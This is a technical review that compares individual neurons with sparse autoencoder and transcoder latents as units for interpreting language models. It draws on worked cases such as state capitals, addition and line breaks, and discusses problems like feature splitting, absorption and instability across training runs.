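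These leftovers also affect the recurrence test. Suppose two training runs learn the same direction for a latent, but each encoder keeps a similarity of 0.6 to its own random start. The similarity between the two encoders is then only 0.64, so the latent counts as not recurring. Some of the instability in the TopK dictionaries may therefore come from unfinished training, so the two tests are not independent evidence against the unaligned latents.

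### Starting from the neurons

If latents stay near their starting point, we can choose a better starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried neuron initialisation, which starts each encoder at the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with a little noise, and each decoder at zero. The rest of training is unchanged. In a dictionary with about 256,000 latents, the share of latents whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. For decoders, the share rose from 12% to 93%.

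The encoder figure is weak evidence about the network, because the encoders began at neuron directions and TopK training may have left them there. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required the encoder and decoder to match the same neuron at above 0.6, only about 30% of the latents qualified. Neuron-aligned latents that started from random directions are better evidence, since training had to move them toward those neurons.

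The two starting points produced dictionaries of similar quality. With 32 active latents per token, neuron initialisation raised the reconstruction error slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209, but improved the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16 and left fewer latents that never activated. Two dictionaries with very different encoders can therefore imitate the layer about equally well, so the training objective leaves much of the choice of latents undetermined.

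### Does the comparison assume that neurons are the real parts?

If the network computes with combinations of neurons, a good latent should match a combination and not any one neuron in it, so the lack of a single-neuron match would not be a fault. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that cross-layer latents that write more to later layers are less similar to neurons, and take this as preliminary evidence that such connections don't reflect the original computation. But a latent that successfully combined work from several layers would not look like one neuron either. The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* is stronger evidence that these connections can misrepresent the computation, because its true circuits are known. In that model, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the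 same behaviour.

Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that a layer can carry out a neuron's role without having a matching unit. They trained student MLPs to imitate an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. One neuron in the original layer responds to opening brackets around asides. A student with a quarter as many neurons had no close match for it (the best similarity was about 0.26). But several of the student's punctuation neurons, especially one for dashes, together pushed the output in the right direction when the original neuron was strongly active. Even a student with the original's design and number of neurons matched only 73% of the original neurons, so a missing match can also result from imperfect training.

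The Jacobian test partly avoids the objection, because a layer's Jacobian describes how its outputs depend on its inputs, however we divide the layer into units. But the test is biased toward neuron-aligned latents. The Jacobian is a sum of terms, one for each neuron, and the similarity between a latent's term and a neuron's is the product of their encoder and decoder similarities. If a latent matches a strongly active neuron at 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, its term has a similarity of at least about 0.49 to that neuron's by definition, so the low score of the other latents is more informative.

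That low score could be unfair to latents that represent combinations of neurons. Suppose ten ReLU neurons all switch on for one feature, and their input vectors are orthogonal to one another, as are their value vectors. A latent that reads the average of their input vectors and writes the average of their value vectors can reproduce the feature perfectly, yet its similarity to the Jacobian of those ten neurons is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. Ten latents that each copied one neuron would together score 1. Olah expects superposition to "blur" the Jacobian in a similar way, and concludes that we shouldn't want a transcoder to match it perfectly.

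In this example, a latent that copied just one of the ten neurons would also score 0.32, so the test doesn't always favour copies. But gated neurons have steeper slopes when they are more active, so the most active ones dominate the Jacobian. A combination of hundreds of weakly active neurons could matter to the output but hardly show up in the Jacobian. The test also covers only tiny changes to the input, whereas researchers usually switch a unit off or amplify it. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether a transcoder and the original layer respond similarly to such large interventions.

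The objection doesn't apply to the recurrence test, which compares latents only with other latents. A combination of hundreds of neurons would pass if both training runs found it. The results are evidence against most unaligned latents in TopK dictionaries, though leftover random directions make that evidence weaker. The results don't settle the question for JumpReLU. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a latent reflects the network. Olah's latent for the repeated input would probably appear in every run, because it comes from the training data. A meaningful latent may also fail to recur. If the network represents a quantity along a continuous curve, two runs may place their latents at different points on it.

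Distance from initialisation measures how much training changed a latent, and it doesn't assume anything about neurons either. A latent near its starting direction may simply not have finished training, so its position doesn't show that the network contains nothing it could learn.

Many unaligned latents also seem to be related to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched each Gemma Scope latent that was active at least ten times in a large sample with the neuron whose direction was most similar. When a latent was active, its matching neuron was among the 128 strongest in the layer 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. They also trained a transcoder in which each latent belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is. Its reconstruction error was 0.221, not much worse than an ordinary transcoder's 0.195. These results support Ye and colleagues' more optimistic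 explanation, that a transcoder divides a neuron's activity into simpler parts, but they don't show that the network uses the same divisions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski list further limits of their evidence. They studied base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text, and looked mainly at strong activations on single tokens. They have no method for understanding combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, the kind that Dunefsky and colleagues had in mind. They also did not rigorously test whether a transcoder could work without neuron-aligned latents, so we don't know whether copying neurons is necessary for imitating a layer or just easy.

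## Do neurons and latents give the same roles in worked cases?

Even if many latents resemble neurons, explaining a behaviour with latents could lead to a different explanation than explaining it with neurons. We can check this with behaviours that people have analysed in both bases, by asking whether a unit responds to only one thing, whether changing it has the expected effect, and whether other units share its role.

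### State capitals

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The paper traces the answer with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents, grouping the important latents by hand according to related meanings. In the resulting graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skips the Texas step runs in parallel.

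They then intervened on the original model by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the results could not influence the labels.

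Arora and colleagues put the same question to a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used RelP to find 257 neurons that contributed to the answer. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

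They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. By rescaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. This neuron therefore has a strong and predictable effect, and they found it without a dictionary.

The neurons do less well on the other two questions. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has to do with words ending in "un". Each group contains two to six neurons, so the role belongs to the group rather than to any single neuron. But Lindsey and colleagues also had to group the latents, and they call their simplified diagrams subjective.

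### Did the selection create the match?

Arora and colleagues already knew the six groups when they chose their 23 neurons, only about 9% of the circuit. With 257 neurons to choose from, all relevant to a question about a state capital, it isn't very surprising that some had descriptions mentioning capitals, states or Texas.

The descriptions came from a database that Choi and colleagues had written earlier for general use, so they weren't tailored to this question. But relying on them means the method misses any neuron with a poor description, however much it contributes. It can also include a neuron whose description fits but which contributes something else here, as may have happened with the "state" group.

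Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits because the neurons are always active and don't seem to carry information about any particular task. Seven of the 12 appear in their results for another task, in which the model guesses a user's gender. None of the seven has a usable description, yet several have some of the highest attribution scores. For six of them, the scores separate non-binary users from the rest almost perfectly. So a neuron that is always active may still have a role in a task.

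The steering results are better evidence than the labels, because a badly labelled group would be unlikely to change the answer in the expected way. But the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each group and tested the six groups on only one question. It would help to have someone who doesn't know the groups sort all 257 neurons, or to steer random groups drawn from the other 234.

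The comparison is also between two models. It suggests that both use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching Austin, but it can't show that a particular latent corresponds to a particular neuron. To show that, we need cases where researchers have studied both bases in the same model.

### Addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around it. To show this, they took activations from the prompt "6+8=" and copied the part that encodes the sum into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

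The addition takes place in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write the sum. They first identified a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum (16 for plain addition). They then selected the neurons whose value vectors keep at least 40% of their length when projected onto those directions. A random vector would keep only about 6%.

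The model represents the sum n by its position on several circles, each with its own period T:

position = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

We can think of each circle as a dial. A dial with a period of 10 turns once every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit of the sum. It can't distinguish 14 from 24, but dials with longer periods can. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for questions about months, where we might have expected 12. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with one of these periods, and the neuron writes to the dial with the same period.

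Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for this layer, selecting latents by the same 40% rule. In a public transcoder with about 131,000 latents, 87 met it. Of these, 63 each had a decoder that closely matched one of the neurons. Over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of these latents had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the matching neurons. The other 24 matched less well, and only 10 of them were active on addition problems.

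Shabalin and Piotrowski then removed the contributions of different groups from the layer's output:

| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| The 63, at double strength | 43.7% |
| The 24 others | no noticeable change |

The paper's main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to the neuron-aligned latents, but that figure comes from removing all 87 latents. Removing the 63 closely matched latents causes a drop of only 19 points.

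They regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, since removing these alone has no noticeable effect, even at four times normal strength. But once the 63 are gone, removing the 24 lowers performance by another 45 points. If this were a simple loss of signal, the 24 would have to contribute more than the 63, because removing all 87 does more damage than removing the 63 at double strength. Removing the 24 alone would then do damage too, which it doesn't. Each group may instead compensate when the other is removed, for example because they carry overlapping information about the last digit. In that case, they share a role that the 28 neurons show more clearly.

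The neurons' descriptions are a weak point, though. In the chat version of the same model, Arora and colleagues searched later layers for neurons that help when the sum has a particular last digit, because Ameisen and colleagues had found latents of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. This is unlikely to be luck, since they found no neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 when they used the same method.

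Yet the automatic descriptions don't explicitly mention last digits. The neuron that best identifies sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, which hints at its role. Someone who read only the descriptions would probably miss the mechanism, even though a plot of the neurons' scores for every pair of numbers makes their role obvious.

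### Line breaks

To write text in lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond most at a certain position in the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B and asked whether single neurons show the same pattern.

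They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded each unit's average response at each position. They then examined the eight latents in layer 20 with the clearest peaks. Seven had a matching neuron that peaked at the same position, and the correlation between the two response curves ranged from 0.44 to 0.98 across these pairs. Most of the pairs also had similar weights.

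A similar curve is weak evidence by itself. The eighth latent had a broad peak, and its curve correlated above 0.7 with those of 462 neurons, none of which had similar weights. Many units with a single broad bump will look alike in such a comparison. The share of latents that are neuron-aligned also depends on which layer and latents are chosen. Across all 34 layers, 142 latents had some kind of peak, and only 27 of these (19%) were neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the filter that selected the 142 too loose, so the true share for clearly peaked latents is probably between 19% and seven in eight.

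The latents also split the roles of single neurons. One neuron in layer 20 peaks at one position when its activation is positive and at another when it is negative, and a separate latent matches each sign. This is slightly clearer, though we could get the same result by treating the neuron's two signs as two units. In layer 21, two latents match the same sign of a single neuron but peak at slightly different positions. This could be a real distinction, or the transcoder may have placed two latents at arbitrary points along a continuous scale.

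Removing neurons in these layers only slightly reduced the model's accuracy in predicting line breaks, and the directions that encode position had more influence in the first few layers. So although the two bases agree about what the units respond to, this case hardly tests whether they agree about the units' effects. An average over positions also doesn't show whether a unit responds to anything besides position.

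### The colour red

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a different picture when they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on that word, and all three were polysemantic:

| Neuron | Responds to | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | colour words in general, and the word "color" | 8.0 |
| 5039 | "red", but also "transparent", "display" and "visibility" | 5.3 |
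| 10102 | words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" | 1.4 |

No neuron stands for red, but removing the first two in the table confirmed that together they push the model towards the answer. One of the researchers' own transcoders had several latents whose strongest examples all contained the word "red". Two of these latents matched no single neuron closely, but their decoders were close to a mixture of four neurons' value vectors, with the largest weights on neurons 5039 and 7405. The similarity rose from 0.73 with neuron 5039 alone to 0.85 with the mixture for one latent, and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the other.

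To see why a mixture helps, suppose neuron 5039 has an activation of 5 on both "red" and "transparent", and neuron 7405 has an activation of 8 on both "red" and "blue". Adding 0.7 times the first activation to 0.4 times the second gives 6.7 for "red", 3.5 for "transparent" and 3.2 for "blue", so a unit with a threshold of 5 would respond only to "red". Latents don't take the neurons' activations as input, but a latent whose input direction is a mixture of the neurons' input directions can work in much the same way.

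Here the latents are clearly better at responding to only one thing. They also sorted neuron 5039's other activations sensibly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the neuron's 4,096 strongest activations, those for "red" formed a separate group. One latent covered most of the examples about appearance and visibility, and another covered most of those about transparency in the sense of openness.

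The case is less convincing on the other two questions. The researchers report intervening on the neurons but not on the "red" latents, so the latents' effects are only estimates from an attribution graph. Both mixed latents were also active at the same time, so neither fills the role alone.

The result also depends on the dictionary. The "red" latents come from an older transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on activations from a slightly different place in the model. In the graph from the public Gemma Scope transcoder, the relevant latents were all neuron-aligned, and the one for neuron 5039 also responded to both "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary and are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" as a separate feature.

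We could also describe this case without a dictionary by saying that neurons 5039 and 7405 together mean "red", since later layers can use a combination as easily as a single neuron. The transcoder's advantage is that it found the combination and gave it a single unit. The layer's 10,240 neurons form over 52 million pairs, too many to check by hand.

### When do the two bases disagree?

In the capital, addition and line-break cases, some neurons already had roughly the role researchers were looking for, or researchers could group a few neurons with similar roles. A transcoder can then do little more than copy those neurons. The red case was different because "red" lay in the overlap between neurons with broader roles, one for colours and another for "red" and several unrelated words.

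The two-word phrases in the earlier probing test fit this pattern. "Social security" is where "social" and "security" overlap, and latents were far more likely than neurons to activate most strongly on the phrase itself. Latents may therefore help most when a feature is narrower than anything a single neuron responds to. This explanation is based on very few examples, and even for the phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that the latents necessarily reflect features the model uses.

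A task about opposites shows another way single neurons can fall short. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They found neurons for the language, the word and the property in question (such as temperature). Latents of the same three kinds were already known from Claude. But they found no single neuron for the relation "opposite of" that was active in every case. Many neurons may share that role, or the attention layers may carry it. Arora and colleagues didn't trace latents in Llama, so we can't tell whether a dictionary would have isolated the relation.

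We can't estimate from these cases how often neurons are enough. Even with four randomly chosen behaviours and agreement between the two bases on three, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 99%. These cases also weren't chosen at random. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose addition because it was already known to have a very clean mechanism in a few neurons, which favours agreement.

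The choice of layers also makes agreement more likely. The addition, line-break and colour comparisons come mostly from layers 18 to 22 of models with 32 or 34 layers. Neuron-aligned latents are generally rarer in early layers, so the two bases may disagree more often there. To measure how often the bases disagree, researchers would need to pick prompts at random, trace each one in both bases of the same model, and count both the prompts they could explain and those they couldn't.

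## What ambiguities does a learned basis bring with it?

In the translation example, one transcoder had latents for "red" alone, while the nearest latent in another also responded to "transparent". A trained network has one set of neurons, but anyone training a dictionary on it must choose the number of latents, how many can be active at once, and the random starting weights. Each choice can change the latents, and therefore the roles we assign to parts of the network.

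### No natural size

A larger dictionary often divides one latent into several, which researchers call splitting. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting would be less of a problem if it stopped at some width, leaving a complete set of latents that we couldn't divide further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a set using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They first added latents, one at a time, from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information,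 and the added latent duplicates it.

They found both kinds. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responds to "make sure". On text that activates it, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information that the larger one captured, not just representing it more coarsely.

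Larger dictionaries can have the opposite problem of merging separate features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two of them must be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" latent, even if the network represents "blue" and "square" separately.

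To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the researchers also chose the second SAE's width, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so its parts aren't necessarily the basic ones either.

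One suggestion is to try several widths for the learned basis and choose the one that suits the task. The neuron basis has no width to choose, but its neurons often combine unrelated features. A "blue square" latent at least has a clear meaning, though that meaning may not correspond to any single unit in the network.

### Exceptions that a description misses

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the latent still seems to have a clear role. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, where s and t are orthogonal unit vectors, and the word "short" produces s + t. Two latents, one for each direction, can reproduce this with an activation of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single latent along s + t needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second is sparser.

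The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", or s would be counted twice. Its real role is to detect words that start with S, except "short" and every other word whose latent has absorbed the same direction.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first reproduced this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stayed inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

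They then found a real example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. The decoder of latent 1085 points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as that of latent 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as a typical activation of latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

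To test whether the model relies on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed only its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They measured how often absorption happens by finding words on which all the latents for a letter were inactive, even though a simple classifier could still read the letter from the layer's activations. They counted a case only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. This misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, so the true rate is probably higher. They still found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

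Neurons scored close to zero on the related test in SAEBench, but so did untrained neurons. The Matryoshka SAE is one proposed fix for dictionaries. Its first latents must reconstruct the activations without the later ones, so a general latent near the start can't depend on a later, more specific latent to cover its exceptions. This removes part of the incentive for absorption, but it doesn't guarantee that the latents match the network's features.

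### Another random start gives other latents

Two SAEs can learn different latents even if they have the same width and are trained on the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

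Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it, so a researcher who trained only that SAE would have missed this latent.

The overlap depends heavily on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found less of it in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and more of it after longer training. Older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three sparsity levels. These are the shares of latents with a close match in both of the other SAEs:

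| Latents active per token | Share with a match in both other SAEs |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

These SAEs were for the very small Pythia 70M, and Lim and colleagues compared only decoders, which makes a match easier. The first two figures therefore don't contradict the lower ones for Llama, but they do show that dictionaries don't always differ in most of their latents. Rarely active latents only partly explain the collapse at 256. Only 21% of the latents there were active often enough to study, but even among these, only about 16% had matches.

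A latent can also fail to reappear because different runs learn different axes for the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with latents along the usual axes, and another uses (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles and cover the same region. No latent in one SAE has a similarity above 0.67 to any latent in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of them would count as shared.

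*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports evidence for this explanation from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents differed individually, but as a group they occupied a similar region each time. This overlap is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the region's effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal.

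Their removal experiment is more reassuring. Unstable latents are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones also responded more often to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

They then tried to build a more consistent dictionary. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and scored similarly on SAEBench. Further training made some of its latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

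Pooling requires several training runs, but it may be possible to predict stability from just one. Lim and colleagues did so with an AUC of 0.87, using six simple measurements of each latent. The best single predictor was how closely a latent's ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary point in its direction. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The matched latents' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, so these were not just matches with the wrong neighbour.

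Retraining a dictionary doesn't change the network's neurons, and latents that closely match a neuron also tend to reappear in the new dictionary. Neurons depend on a random initialisation too, but only the network's own. That dependence creates uncertainty in either basis when we generalise from one network to another.

### Activity without a latent

A dictionary reproduces activations only approximately, so an exact description needs an error term:

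h = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c + ε

The vector ε is the part of the activation that the latents leave out. If it consisted only of features that don't yet have a latent, a wide enough dictionary would eliminate it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by trying to predict ε linearly from the original activations.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, but the dictionary reproduces only the first. The error for the point (3, 4) is (0, 4), and a linear map that sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second predicts the error for every point. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, linear maps from the layer's activations explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries get wider, which fits the idea that it contains features the dictionary is missing.

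As the dictionaries grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers of Gemma 2, provided that the number of active latents per token was constant. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this part alone, it reconstructed its input less well than an SAE trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Still, leaving out the unpredictable part increased the model's loss in proportion to that part's size.

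Choosing the latents' activations more carefully for each input reduced the SAE's error only slightly. Predicting part of the error from the SAE outputs of earlier layers and components reduced it more, but then a layer's latents no longer account for that layer's activity by themselves.

Neurons have no error term if we keep them all. If we threshold them, the neurons we drop create an error, and the ten strongest neurons per token reproduced far less of the layer's output than an SAE did. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider about 50 active neurons per token a good choice, but the 50th and 51st neurons may have almost the same activation, so the line between "on" and "off" is partly arbitrary.

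The choice of how many neurons to include is easier to check than the width of a dictionary. If we raise the threshold from 50 neurons to 100, the first 50 remain and we can see exactly what the others add. But a new dictionary trained with twice as many latents may contain few of the old ones.

### Good scores without learned features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), descriptions of the latents had similar fuzzing scores whether the weights were trained or random. The trained network had a clearer advantage in smaller models. When the researchers also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance, so the describable patterns seem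 to come from the text.

In every layer of the random networks, though, latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are, as well as comparing their scores with those from a random network.

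Neurons need the same comparison, since untrained neurons can also be easy to describe. But with a dictionary, there is a second thing to randomise. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, which restricted SAEs by keeping their decoder vectors close to the random starting directions (at a similarity of at least 0.8). These are the scores:

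| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs were only partly random. Their encoders were free to learn, and a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start. The result therefore doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless.

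To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the newer JumpReLU, BatchTopK (a variant that spreads its active latents unevenly over inputs) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data. TopK recovered the most features here but was less consistent than ReLU in the experiments with different random starts, so consistency and correctness need separate tests.

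### Cross-layer latents can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder brings a further problem, because each latent can write to every later layer. In the longer LessWrong version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues demonstrate it with a two-layer model whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

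e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was ever active. Four first-layer latents each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is "yes", and added that answer directly to the second layer's output. A circuit built from these latents would show one step where the model takes two. The model does take both steps, since cutting the connection between its two layers destroys the answer.

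The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. This penalty usually depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. Concatenating four vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 2, so one latent that writes to four layers has a penalty of 2, while four separate latents would have a total penalty of 4. With a TopK dictionary, the extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

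Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Lange and colleagues also studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The same happened with a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested that the model had memorised the text.

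The steering result favours the ordinary transcoders, but nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues concede that in this case the model may really use a lookup table.

They consider the most promising fix to be penalizing a latent separately for each layer it writes to. They have not tested this, but a reader who tried a version on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes dividing the active latents among layers dynamically. That may suit layers that do different amounts of work, but it doesn't by itself stop early latents from taking over later steps.

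Neurons can't skip steps in this way, because each writes only to its own layer's output. A circuit of neurons can still omit a step if many weakly active neurons carry it out together and all of them fall below the threshold.

### Comparing the two bases

The table sets these problems beside their counterparts in the neuron basis.

| Source of ambiguity | With neurons | With latents | How to measure it | Can we reduce it? |
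|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's role has extra meanings or exceptions | Several unrelated meanings, especially at weak activations | Absorption | Test the description on weak activations and on cases where the unit should be active | Partly: keep strong neuron activations, or train the dictionary differently |
| Several units share a role | Many neurons contribute to one behaviour | Splitting | Count the units a behaviour needs, and compare dictionary widths | Partly, by grouping units |
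| There is no natural setting | Threshold | Width and sparsity | Vary the setting and repeat the analysis | No, but we can choose it for the task |
| Units depend on a random start | Only that of the network | Also that of the dictionary | Match units between training runs | Partly, with longer training or pooled latents |
| Some activity is missing | Only after thresholding | Reconstruction error | Measure the missing variance and its effect on predictions | Partly |
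| Patterns in the text look like learned roles | Yes | Yes | Compare with random networks | No, but we can allow for it |
| Steps are missing from a circuit | If their neurons fall below the threshold | If a cross-layer latent replaces them | Intervene on the original model | Yes for neurons, by keeping more; unproven for cross-layer latents |

### Does a latent have to be unique?

Defenders of dictionaries can accept these faults and still prefer latents. Researchers can measure most of the faults and have already reduced some, as the pooled SAE shows. They can also train a better dictionary for the same network, whereas changing a polysemantic neuron means changing the network itself.

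They can also argue that a latent doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. If amplifying a latent reliably changes an answer in the way its description predicts, that finding holds even if another dictionary has no such latent.

*PhysSAE* (2026) offers some support from networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents from different dictionaries had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of the latents' causal effects remained stable when the researchers retrained the networks.

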